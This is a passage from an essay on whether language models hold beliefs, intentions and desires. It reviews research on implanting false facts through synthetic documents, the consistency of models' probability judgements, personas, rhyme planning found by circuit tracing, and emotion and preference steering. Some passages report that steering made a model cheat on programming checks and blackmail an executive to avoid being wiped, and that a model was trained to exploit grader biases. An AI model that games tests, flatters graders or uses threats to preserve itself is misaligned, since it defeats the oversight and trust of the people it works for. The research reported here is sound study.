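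*What happens when you train models on false facts* seems to contradict this, because related claims that started with very low probabilities rose the most. But that study measured how far each probability moved, while Slocum and colleagues measured how strongly the model favoured the false fact after training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the probability of the cake fact rose by 0.38 to only 0.47, while that of a claim about a new dwarf planet rose by just 0.09 to 0.94. The cake fact also spread differently in the two models, although both were trained on documents about it, so the documents alone can't explain the difference.

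Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. The warnings weakened the egregious implanted facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the models easily recognised such documents as false when asked about them. A rational reader would have ignored the documents, so this result is a problem for anyone who uses Dennett's method to predict what a model will come to believe. The training-history reading fits the result better, because training made the false statements more probable despite the warnings.

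In a similar experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false fact was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave answers that fitted the fact. The warnings were also present throughout training and absent from the tests, yet models still learned the more plausible facts. The training-history reading has trouble explaining this difference, even if a follower of Skinner treats the instruction as a signal, like the light above the rat's lever. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction put the model into a role, and that training changed the role rather than the model's ordinary way of answering. If so, predicting the effect of a text requires knowing how the model was organised when it was trained on that text.

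Sutradhar and Roger got models to act on false facts that appeared in none of their training documents. They trained a model on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by a statement of its fact inside a special tag. They then prompted the model with a new false fact in the same tag. Before this training, the model acted on such facts without citing the prompt in 9% of its answers to simple questions. This rose to 65% after training on 100 other facts and to 86% after 10,000. Skinner's account of instructions could explain this, since the model had learned to treat whatever appeared in the tag as true. When challenged, models gave up the new facts more readily than facts they had learned from documents.

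A defender of the training-history reading can reply that the model's earlier knowledge also came from training. *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that pre-training may have outweighed the invented documents simply because it used hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens, against their hundreds of millions. A complete history might therefore predict how far each fact spreads. But Slocum and colleagues based their predictions on the probabilities that the original model assigned to the answers, not on that history. Those probabilities, like the chess program's weight for rooks, are facts about the model's present state.

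## Predicting sixteen answers from one degree of belief

On the predictive reading, a model that states one oven temperature but uses another in its recipes is hard to credit with a belief about oven temperatures. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, the economist Alex Smolin and the machine-learning researcher Bryan Wilder measured how common such mismatches are. They asked nine models sixteen questions about each of many cases, then tested whether one number per case, standing for the model's degree of belief, could predict the answers. A degree of belief is how likely someone takes a claim to be, so a person who thinks rain and sunshine equally likely has a degree of belief of 0.5 in rain.

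### Sixteen questions about one patient

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from each of three subjects. In the medical cases, the model reads a short profile of a patient from a US health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. One profile describes a 70-year-old man who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure. In the social cases, the model reads part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judges whether one player is a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it reads about two versions of a survey experiment and judges which produced the higher average result.

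The sixteen questions about each case ask for the same judgement in different ways.

| Type of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | How probable is it that this patient has the disease? |
| Choice of five answers | 2 | Is it very unlikely, somewhat unlikely, and so on? |
| Plain decision | 1 | Should this patient have a screening test? |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20% |
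| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as a needless test |

The last three examples are equivalent for someone who wants the best average result, because the right answer to each is yes if the probability of disease is above 20%. A model that takes the bet but declines to screen the same patient is therefore inconsistent.

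### One number and a simple rule

For each case, the method infers a number z between 0 and 1. A rule then turns z into the probability P that the model will say yes:

logit P = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The threshold τ is the probability at which yes becomes the better answer. β measures how sharply the model switches from no to yes, and α measures any general leaning towards yes or no.

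Suppose a bet gains 2 points if a patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone who gives the disease probability p expects to gain 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points, so the bet is worth taking when p is above τ = 1/3. If the model's z for this patient is 0.4, then logit(z) is −0.405, logit(τ) is −0.693 and the difference is 0.288. With α = 0 and β = 5, logit P is 1.44, and the model accepts the bet with probability 0.81. With β = 1, that probability is 0.57.

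| Degree of belief z | Probability of accepting if β = 5 | If β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.6 | 0.996 | 0.75 |

A model with a β of 5 usually chooses the option that is better given its degree of belief, while one with a β of 1 often doesn't. A negative α makes the model less likely to accept. If α is −2 and β is 5, z must reach 0.43 before the model is as likely to accept as to decline.

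Without such a rule, a single number could fit any set of answers. Thirteen of the questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns. Someone could number the patterns and set z to the number of the one the model produced, but z would then label the answers without measuring belief. The rule prevents this because a higher z can only make each yes more likely. If the model never answered at random, each answer could switch only once, from no to yes, as z rose, so at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns would be possible. Randomness makes other patterns possible, but under the rule they are less likely.

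Smolin and Wilder also fitted the rule on some cases and tested it on others. In the test cases, they inferred z from one group of answers and predicted the rest, so they never used an answer to predict itself. For example, a model that accepts a bet at 4 to 1 but declines one at 2 to 1 probably has a z between 0.2 and 0.33, so it should give a probability in that range and agree to screen the patient if the threshold is 10%.

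In the main test, each yes-or-no question had its own α and β, so a model could be consistently more cautious about bets than about screening without making the fit worse. A harder test, on kinds of question or subject left out of the fitting, used the rule with τ, which applies the same α and β to every question.

### How well the number predicted the answers

For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95. This index is the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order, so random guessing would score 0.5. The predictions' squared error was also about 60% to 90% lower than the error from always guessing a question's average answer. Weak models scored much lower, and their answers rose only slightly with z, with a lot of noise.

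The harder test gave a similar result. Smolin and Wilder fitted the shared rule to two of the three kinds of decision, such as thresholds and costs, and used it to predict the third. They also fitted it to two subjects and predicted decisions in the remaining one. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became considerably worse for the others. The result is therefore not limited to kidney disease. A simple risk calculator that worked from a patient's age could give sixteen consistent answers about kidneys, but it could not answer questions about werewolves.

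Using two numbers per case instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions, though it should have if a model had judged bets by one standard and screening by another. A more flexible curve did not noticeably improve them either.

Another method is to ask the model for a probability. For the best models, that single answer gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, where chance is 0.5, the single answer would give more than 0.86. The single answer was much less predictive for the weaker models.

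Weaker models also responded to the wording of a choice. They often accepted a bet only at a higher z than they required for the equivalent decision about a threshold. Such a model's answers may still depend on one degree of belief, but an observer has to learn how the model converts that degree into each kind of answer. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail, switched its answer close to the threshold in its instructions regardless of the wording.

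### When models bet against what they say

Other experiments seem to contradict these results. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models about future events and measured their confidence in the answers. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 to bet at the odds on a prediction market, where people trade on what will happen. No model bet on the side its confidence favoured more than 79% of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet against it. Nearly all the models had bet sensibly on a coin toss, so they could do the task.

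A model's choices under two different payoff rules had a correlation of about 90%, so the bets were not random. One possible explanation is that the models backed whichever outcome seemed more likely and gave too little weight to the price. If a model gives an event a probability of 60% and the market price implies 80%, the event is overpriced by the model's estimate and the model should bet against it. A model that bets on the event anyway has made a poor decision, but it may still believe the probability it stated. A weaker explanation is that the models treated the market price as new evidence, but a model that moved from 60% only part of the way towards 80% would still have reason to bet against the event.

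Pal and colleagues suggest that their confidence measures may be partly at fault, and that the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. They also found that a model's calibration, meaning how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right, was a poor predictor of whether it acted on that confidence.

Pal and colleagues' results conflict less with Smolin and Wilder's than they appear to. Pal and colleagues count every bet on the wrong side as an inconsistency, whereas a steady bias in a model's bets doesn't worsen Smolin and Wilder's main fit. The two experiments also have no models in common, and the earlier one used older models. But the shared rule does penalise differences between kinds of question, and the best models still did well, so their success doesn't come only from a lenient test. Giving the newer models the market questions would show how much of the difference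 in results comes from the models.

The newer models might still fail at other decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence is informative, but that they mostly fail to use it when deciding whether to answer a question, and keep answering even when mistakes carry heavy penalties. This may be partly because models tend to revert to their own preferences when a user specifies different ones, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports. A model might then agree with the user about the facts and still not follow the user's instructions about what to do.

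### Knowing more than one says

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information the model uses in its decisions. Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 20% chance of having a disease, and 20 of them have it. In a separate chat, the model diagnoses the disease in 40 of the 100. If the 20% reflects all the information behind the diagnoses, about 8 of those 40 should have the disease. If 12 do, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability left out.

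Yamin, Wilder and colleagues ran this test on four medical datasets with GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The stated probabilities failed it in all sixteen combinations of dataset and model setup, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Knowing the model's decision reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama and about 5% or 6% for the others.

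Noise in the reports could produce this result even if a model has one degree of belief. A model whose degree of belief for a patient is 0.3 might write 0.2 in one chat. Its decision in another chat would still depend on the 0.3, so the decision would add information to the stated probability. Smolin and Wilder allow for this by treating the stated probability as one of sixteen imperfect measurements of z. When they repeated the test with z in place of the stated probability, the best models' average relative violation was below 5%. But they inferred z partly from the decision under test, which probably made the test easier to pass.

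### Degrees of belief that don't add up

Degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. The probability that a share price moves within a certain range should equal the sum of the probabilities for its lower and upper halves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) describes a case in which a model gave the halves probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the whole range 0.8167. Someone who bet against the model at those odds could make a profit whatever the price did. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

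Andrews and Sarkar asked fifteen models for forecasts of this kind, each in a separate session, and found that Dutch books were common. The guaranteed profit from betting against the worst model was about a hundred times larger than from betting against the best. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold.

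Models also have trouble revising probabilities. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9, and is then shown a test result that is four times as likely in someone with the disease as in someone without it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, so the probability should rise to 31%. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) found that models made nearly correct revisions when given evidence in some ways, but seemed to follow a rule of thumb when given it in others. The rules of thumb often gave better results on practical tasks than Bayes' rule did, apparently because the models' assumptions about the evidence were wrong. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally break Bayes' rule, but that their revisions improve drastically when they can reason at length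 and run code.

None of this contradicts Smolin and Wilder, who ask about only one claim in each case. They show that a model's answers about whether a patient has kidney disease fit together, but they don't test whether that degree of belief fits the model's view of what causes kidney disease, or how it would change with a new test result. Yamin and colleagues also found that models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily have coherent probabilities. People are similar, since a doctor can act sensibly on her judgement of a patient even if her probabilities are not all coherent. The results are more of a problem for someone who, like Dennett, predicts beliefs by assuming the believer is rational, because that method would get many of the revised probabilities wrong.

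A single number also leaves out how firmly a model holds a belief. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) tests this by telling a model how often something happens and then giving it further evidence. With one wording of the question, no evidence changed the model's estimate, while with another the model updated as if the rate came from 54 observations. If the stated rate is 50%, both wordings would give the same z at first. After the event happens ten times in a row, the first estimate would still be 50%, but the second should rise to (27 + 10) / 64, or about 58%.

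### Whether the belief belongs to the weights or the conversation

The sixteen answers might also be consistent simply because each is a sensible judgement on its own, for example when a patient's profile clearly suggests kidney disease. In that case, z would describe the patient more than the model.

Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment gives some evidence against this. They asked two mid-range models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about 30 cases in each subject without requiring a numerical answer. Each model reasoned about every case five times, and its reasoning differed each time because the software picks words partly at random. The researchers then asked for a probability five times from the end of each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers per model in each subject.

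Differences between branches accounted for about half of the variation among answers to the same case. This would happen, for example, if the branches' averages typically differed from the overall average by 10 percentage points, and answers within a branch typically differed from that branch's average, also by 10. If the weights and the patient's profile had fully determined the model's degree of belief, answers from the same branch would have been no more alike than answers from different branches.

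The researchers also used some answers to predict others, as in the main experiment. Predictions were generally better when both sets of answers came from the same branch, so z contained information about that particular run as well as about the case. Answers from a different branch still had some predictive value, which suggests that the weights give the instances similar starting points.

On the predictive reading, it therefore makes sense to attribute general knowledge to the model's weights and more particular beliefs to an instance. For example, an instance's view of whether the player Jamie is a werewolf may depend on what it has just written about Jamie. Filbry and colleagues similarly distinguish asking for probabilities in separate chats from asking for them in one chat, and regard coherence within one chat as the weaker requirement.

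The branching experiment doesn't show that an instance believes its own reasoning. A model would probably give similar answers after reading five times that Jamie seems suspicious, no matter who wrote it. Researchers could check this by presenting the same reasoning as another player's opinion. If the answers shifted just as much, the model would be responding to the text as it would to any other evidence.

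### Conversations that move between machines

Chalmers, in his work on what people talk to when they use a chatbot, gives two other reasons for not attributing such beliefs to the weights. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), he objects that a model in the abstract doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves too differently in different contexts for any one description of its beliefs to fit. The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip can handle many users' conversations at once.

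Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches to a different model partway through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin disagree about that case. When a model writes a new word, it uses both the earlier words and its stored activations from them. A different model can't use those activations, so it has to process the conversation from the start and compute its own. Suppose the first model suspects Jamie but hasn't said so. Its successor may or may not form the same suspicion from the transcript. On the inner-cause reading, this is a good reason to attribute the suspicion to the first model's instance. Someone who holds the predictive reading can check whether the successor's answers fit the same z.

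### Role-play and personas

A user could also ask the model to play a detective who is certain that Jamie is the werewolf. Its answers might then fit a z of 0.95, even if they would otherwise have fit 0.3. Shanahan and others have described a language model as a simulator that can play a vast range of characters. Beckmann and Butlin explain that one can take this to mean that the beliefs belong to no individual, because the model is too unlike a person and the characters are too short-lived. Shanahan has also suggested that a model's "I" may refer to different things in different contexts.

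Beckmann and Butlin reply that some characters are more stable than this suggests. They describe a study in which Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles and recorded their activations. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. In a long conversation about its own experience, one model gradually moved away from the assistant, and its replies began to include claims that it was conscious. These claims stopped when the researchers kept the model's activations near the assistant's.

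Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a similar conversation. Without changing the text, they edited the stored activations from the model's earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant persona. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time before the edit and always called itself a language model after it. The persona was therefore partly in the activations, and a reader of the transcript could not have predicted the change.

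Personas can also affect what a model represents as true. Beckmann and Butlin cite evidence from Lampinen and colleagues that a truth direction in the activations gives different readings for different personas. But Sturgeon and colleagues found that playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin left a model's representations of truth largely intact, while fine-tuning that made a model broadly malicious changed them more. So the model may only be performing the detective's certainty about Jamie, though a deeper change of persona may change what it believes.

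This leads Beckmann and Butlin to two further views, which they present as serious candidates but don't claim to have proved. On the first, a new mind begins whenever the persona changes during a conversation. On the second, every appearance of the same persona in the same model belongs to one mind, even in separate conversations. The branching experiment poses a problem for the second view. If the assistant gives Jamie 30% in one branch and 50% in another, a single mind would have two degrees of belief in the same claim on the same evidence, though its character and general beliefs could still be consistent.

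Some beliefs seem to extend beyond one persona. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes training a model on immediate reactions that a single core belief would produce. The effect carried over to other roles and to the model's behaviour, but only if the training presented the reactions as the model's own replies. This suggests that the training changed something the roles share.

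Smolin and Wilder did not compare personas, but their method could do so. Researchers could infer z from a model's answers as the detective and use it to predict the same model's answers as the assistant. If predictions succeeded within each role but failed across roles, it would be more useful to attribute the belief about Jamie to the persona than to the whole conversation.

### What a sceptic about inner states can accept

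Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. The sceptic could use a stated probability to predict how a medical assistant will decide, or suspect deception when a model's answer to a user conflicts with its answers to fifteen other questions. The sceptic could even say that the model "believes" the patient is probably healthy, as shorthand for those predictions.

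A follower of Skinner can accept the results too, and might say that training rewarded the more capable models for judging probabilities well and following instructions, which could explain why they are more consistent. But a model's other answers about Jamie are far more useful than its training records for predicting what it will say about Jamie.

The sceptic need not accept that a single state produced the sixteen answers. The model read the patient's profile afresh for each question, with instructions to write out its reasoning before answering. It may have worked out a new probability each time and compared it with the threshold. The answers would then agree because the same weights processed the same profile, as two copies of a calculator agree without sharing a memory. A defender of the inner-cause reading can reply that the same kind of state might have formed in every run, but only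 evidence from inside the model could show this.

Some evidence suggests that a model's internal estimates can differ from its stated ones. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the two in strategic games. In the early rounds, the internal estimates followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, though the models' revisions became less accurate as play continued.

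A stronger test would combine steering with Smolin and Wilder's rule. Researchers would look for a state in the model's activations that tracks z, and change it to shift z from 0.2 to 0.4 while leaving the patient's profile unchanged. In the example with a β of 5, the probability of accepting the bet at 2 to 1 should rise from 0.03 to 0.81. The model should also report a probability of about 40% and agree to screen the patient at a threshold of 33%. If only the reported probability changed, the researchers would have found what controls the report, but not a belief that guides the decisions.

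## A rhyme planned in advance as an intention inside a model

Researchers at Anthropic have changed a state inside a model and found that its later choices changed to match, though the state was closer to an intention than to a degree of belief. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024, writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

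The model could have improvised, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to fit. The couplet would look the same either way. According to Anthropic, the team had guessed that the model improvised.

### How researchers find and trace features

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so its activation is hard to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for dealing with this. Each layer of a language model has one component that moves information between tokens and another that processes the information at each token. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the output of the processing components, and penalise it for errors and for using many of its units at once. The second network's units are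 called features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Nobody specifies in advance what the second network's features should stand for. Researchers name a feature after reading the passages that activate it most and checking which words it makes more likely. The "green" feature, for instance, activates on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelt.

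The researchers then build a replacement model, in which the features stand in for the original processing components. For each prompt, they add corrections that make up for the second network's errors. They also keep a fixed record of which earlier tokens the original model drew on. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, to which every earlier feature contributes

activation × connection weight.

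Suppose a feature for words that rhyme with "grab it" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 into the "rabbit" feature. A feature for animals has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, and the corrections add 0.2. The total input to the "rabbit" feature is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 2, so the rhyme feature supplies 60% of it. Researchers can work back from the output in this way to draw a graph of which features influenced which, and keep only the most influential.

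The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after "grab it", which is a separate token. At that token, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model wrote any of the second line.

### Removing "rabbit" and inserting "green"

A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line, ending in "a powerful habit" according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025). They also suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" while inserting the "green" feature found in another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

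They then inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After the line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote of a meadow's "verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote of "the path of a lone white rabbit".

This experiment shows that a state representing the coming rhyme existed before the model wrote it, and that changing the state changed the rhyme. A probe could have shown only that the rhyme was readable at the line break. Changing the state also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. The "rabbit" features had promoted the word "like" by activating features for comparisons, and when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a transition that suited "habit" instead. This is much of what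 people expect of an intention. Bratman, for example, argued that intending to do something leads people to work out how to do it.

But neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light". A poet who had settled on "green" would notice this and choose another word, because the point of the plan was to rhyme. In these examples the model kept the word even though it didn't rhyme. The inserted feature may have been strong enough to override whatever would normally correct such a mistake, but the result shows that a planned word can control a line even when it doesn't rhyme.

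The "green" feature responds to the word in ordinary text too, so its content seems to be just "green", with nothing about ending a line. If an active "rabbit" feature is an intention to end the line with "rabbit", that is because of when it is active and what it does next, which the name "rabbit" leaves out. The same problem arose with the closed bridge, where a model could represent the closure without believing that the bridge was closed.

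The tracing method captures only part of what the model does. The features reproduced the original components with an error of about 22%, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems, either because the method missed the others or because the model doesn't always plan. The method also holds fixed which earlier tokens the model drew on, so the graph can't explain why the model drew on "grab it". *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that, in a toy model whose workings were known, this kind of second network could turn a calculation with several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the behaviour. These problems cast more doubt on the route from "grab it" to "rabbit" than on the effect of the "rabbit" features, which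 the researchers measured in the original model.

### Whether other models plan their rhymes

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same thing in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the other rhyme. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line, so the information at the line break was accurate but unused, like the locust's signal of its wing position.

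Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, ran a similar test on small open models and found almost no effect. He thinks this limits where the original finding applies but does not refute it.

| Model | Change at the line break | How often the second line followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Insert "rabbit" or "green" | 70% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Copy activations from a poem with another rhyme | 63%, at the most effective layer |
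| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B | Same | Almost never |
| Small models, up to 2.6 billion parameters | Same | 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They say a model plans only if an internal state both causes a later word and shapes the words before it to fit it. In their simplest test, a model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an", the model has to take account of the word "accountant" before writing it. Qwen-3 models with 14 billion parameters usually managed this, and switching off their features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

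The same models did worse on couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the new lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old lines did, so these models had chosen a sound in advance without writing towards it.

There is also evidence of planning in a newer Claude model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from those descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that these descriptions showed Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit".

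### States that last longer than a line

A plan for a rhyme lasts only a few words, while a want can affect what someone does for years. Lindsey and colleagues found more lasting features in a model that researchers had deliberately trained to score well with automatic graders that had known biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. The features represented these biases and were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant.

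Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, this model answered "Chocolate". When the researchers suppressed the bias features, it answered "vegetables". The change suggests that a standing aim influenced the first answer, though the graph showed that features for recipes in general had contributed more to it than the bias features had. Training seems to have given the model both a concern with what graders like and a simple habit of mentioning chocolate when the subject is food.

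In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, about characters who felt that emotion. To find a direction in the model's activations for each emotion, they averaged the activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then used these directions to steer the model.

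The researchers first had the model choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used for chess players. Steering the model towards "blissful" while it read about an activity raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

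The directions also affected misbehaviour. In one test, the model was given programming tasks for which no honest solution could be fast or general enough to pass the checks. It cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers steered it strongly away from "desperate", and about 70% when they steered it equally strongly towards it. In another test, the model read emails suggesting that an executive who was having an affair was about to wipe it. It blackmailed him in 72% of runs with mild steering towards "desperate" and in none with mild steering away from it.

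Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that the model feels anything. The directions are not specific to the assistant, since they also respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters. They mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words, so they may not amount to a lasting mood.

### A desire or a lever

A direction that makes a behaviour more common could be a desire for what the behaviour achieves, or it could only trigger the behaviour. On Stalnaker's definition, what people do to satisfy a desire depends on what they believe would satisfy it. The action should therefore change when the facts change if the direction is a desire, and stay the same if it only triggers the behaviour.

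In one of Jacopin's experiments, a feature clearly acted as a lever, simply forcing out a word. When he inserted a word's feature at the line break in small models, the word appeared at the start of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead wrote a line that led up to the inserted word and ended with it. Its feature did more than force out a word, because the effect on each earlier word depended on what would make a sensible line.

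"Desperate" is harder to classify. Steering towards it increased both cheating and blackmail, so it doesn't promote just one act, but it isn't a desire for anything in particular either. In both tests, the model already had a goal, and the steering seems to have changed what it would do to achieve it. Under strong steering towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair, which gave up its means of blackmail. Researchers could test whether "desperate" strengthens a desire to survive by telling the model that any threat would get it wiped sooner. If it does, blackmail should become less common under steering. If blackmail stays just as common, the direction is more likely to promote threats or rashness.

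Directions for character traits also lack an object. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links one direction to the usual assistant persona. A model can move along that direction without wanting anything in particular, just as a person can be cheerful without any particular desire.

The best candidate for a want is a direction in a model's activations that Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, call a preference vector. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict from the activations how much a model favoured each task. When they added the direction to Gemma-3-27B's activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time. When they reversed the signs, it chose that task about 1% of the time. A random direction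 of the same size had no effect.

Unlike "desperate", this state has an object, which is the task the words describe. It also changes with the model's preferences. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but the order reversed when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. So if the direction represents a want, the want seems to belong to the persona in that conversation and not to the weights alone.

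The preference vector could still shift choices without working like a desire. It also separates true statements from false ones, so it may represent approval in general. A further test could offer the model its favoured task only after it completes a dull one. If steering with the vector made the model do the dull task to get to the favoured one, the vector would be acting much more like a desire than if it affected only direct choices between the two.

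### What Dennett and Skinner could say about the rabbit

Dennett could say that the model intended to rhyme without looking inside it, because attributing that intention already predicts how its couplets end. He could also test for planning from the outside. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a method in which researchers remove the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then ask the model to fill in the missing word. If the model often supplies a word that rhymes with the missing first line, the rest of the second line must have been leading up to that rhyme.

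Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath nevertheless say that behaviour may not settle whether models really plan or only fake it convincingly. Someone who read only the first line might expect "rabbit" or "habit", but someone who could also see and change the features could control which word the model used. Dennett can welcome this as a better way to predict the model. He also allowed that the brain might contain some writing for passing thoughts, and a planned rhyme is a passing thought.

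The readings differ more on the open models. Suppose Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B both complete a couplet with the same rhyme. On the predictive reading, we can say equally well of each model that it had settled on the rhyme before starting the line, if this predicts their lines equally well. On the inner-cause reading, Ma and Rui's results support saying this of Gemma but not of Llama, which seems to have kept using the first line as it wrote. Llama might still have had a more general intention to rhyme, but the experiment didn't test for one.

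Skinner could call the plan covert behaviour. People often try out a rhyme silently before writing it down, and he regarded such private events as behaviour that only one person can observe. The active "rabbit" feature would then be a silent utterance of "rabbit", which affects the words that follow as a spoken one might. Such features also respond to the written word, which fits this account, but "rabbit" and "habit" being active together fits less well, since a person can't silently say two words at once.

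The plan would still be an inner cause if we called it behaviour. Skinner would still want the model's training to explain the plan, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest how it might. In pre-training, the earlier words come from the training text, so the network never has to finish a line that it has started badly. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own writing, including the results of its poor planning, so it may encourage planning more. Researchers could test this by comparing a model before and after such training.

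But the training history can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "rabbit" in one run and "habit" in another, because the weights, the training history and the first line were the same in both. The researchers had changed only the activations.

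## Measuring what a model wants from forced choices

To find their preference vector, Gilg and colleagues first had to measure which tasks their models preferred. They inferred this from choices, as economists do with people. Someone who chooses a horse over a kayak gives some evidence of wanting the horse more, though they may just live too far from water to use a kayak. Many choices are better evidence, because an observer can check whether they are consistent. For example, a person who picks the horse over the kayak, and the kayak over $10, should also pick the horse over $10. If nearly all the choices are consistent, the observer can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person usually picks the outcome with the higher number.

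### Twenty answers about a horse and a kayak

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and required them to answer "A" or "B". The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders. Suppose a model picks the kayak nine times out of ten when it is option A, but only five times out of ten when it is option B. It has then picked the kayak in 14 of 20 answers, or 70%.

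The researchers assumed that the utility of an outcome varies a little from one answer to the next, around an average μ and with a standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is 0.84. If the horse has a μ of 0.8 and a σ of 0.6, and the kayak has a μ of 0.3 and a σ of 0.8, the formula gives

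P(horse over kayak) = Φ(0.5 / √(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69.

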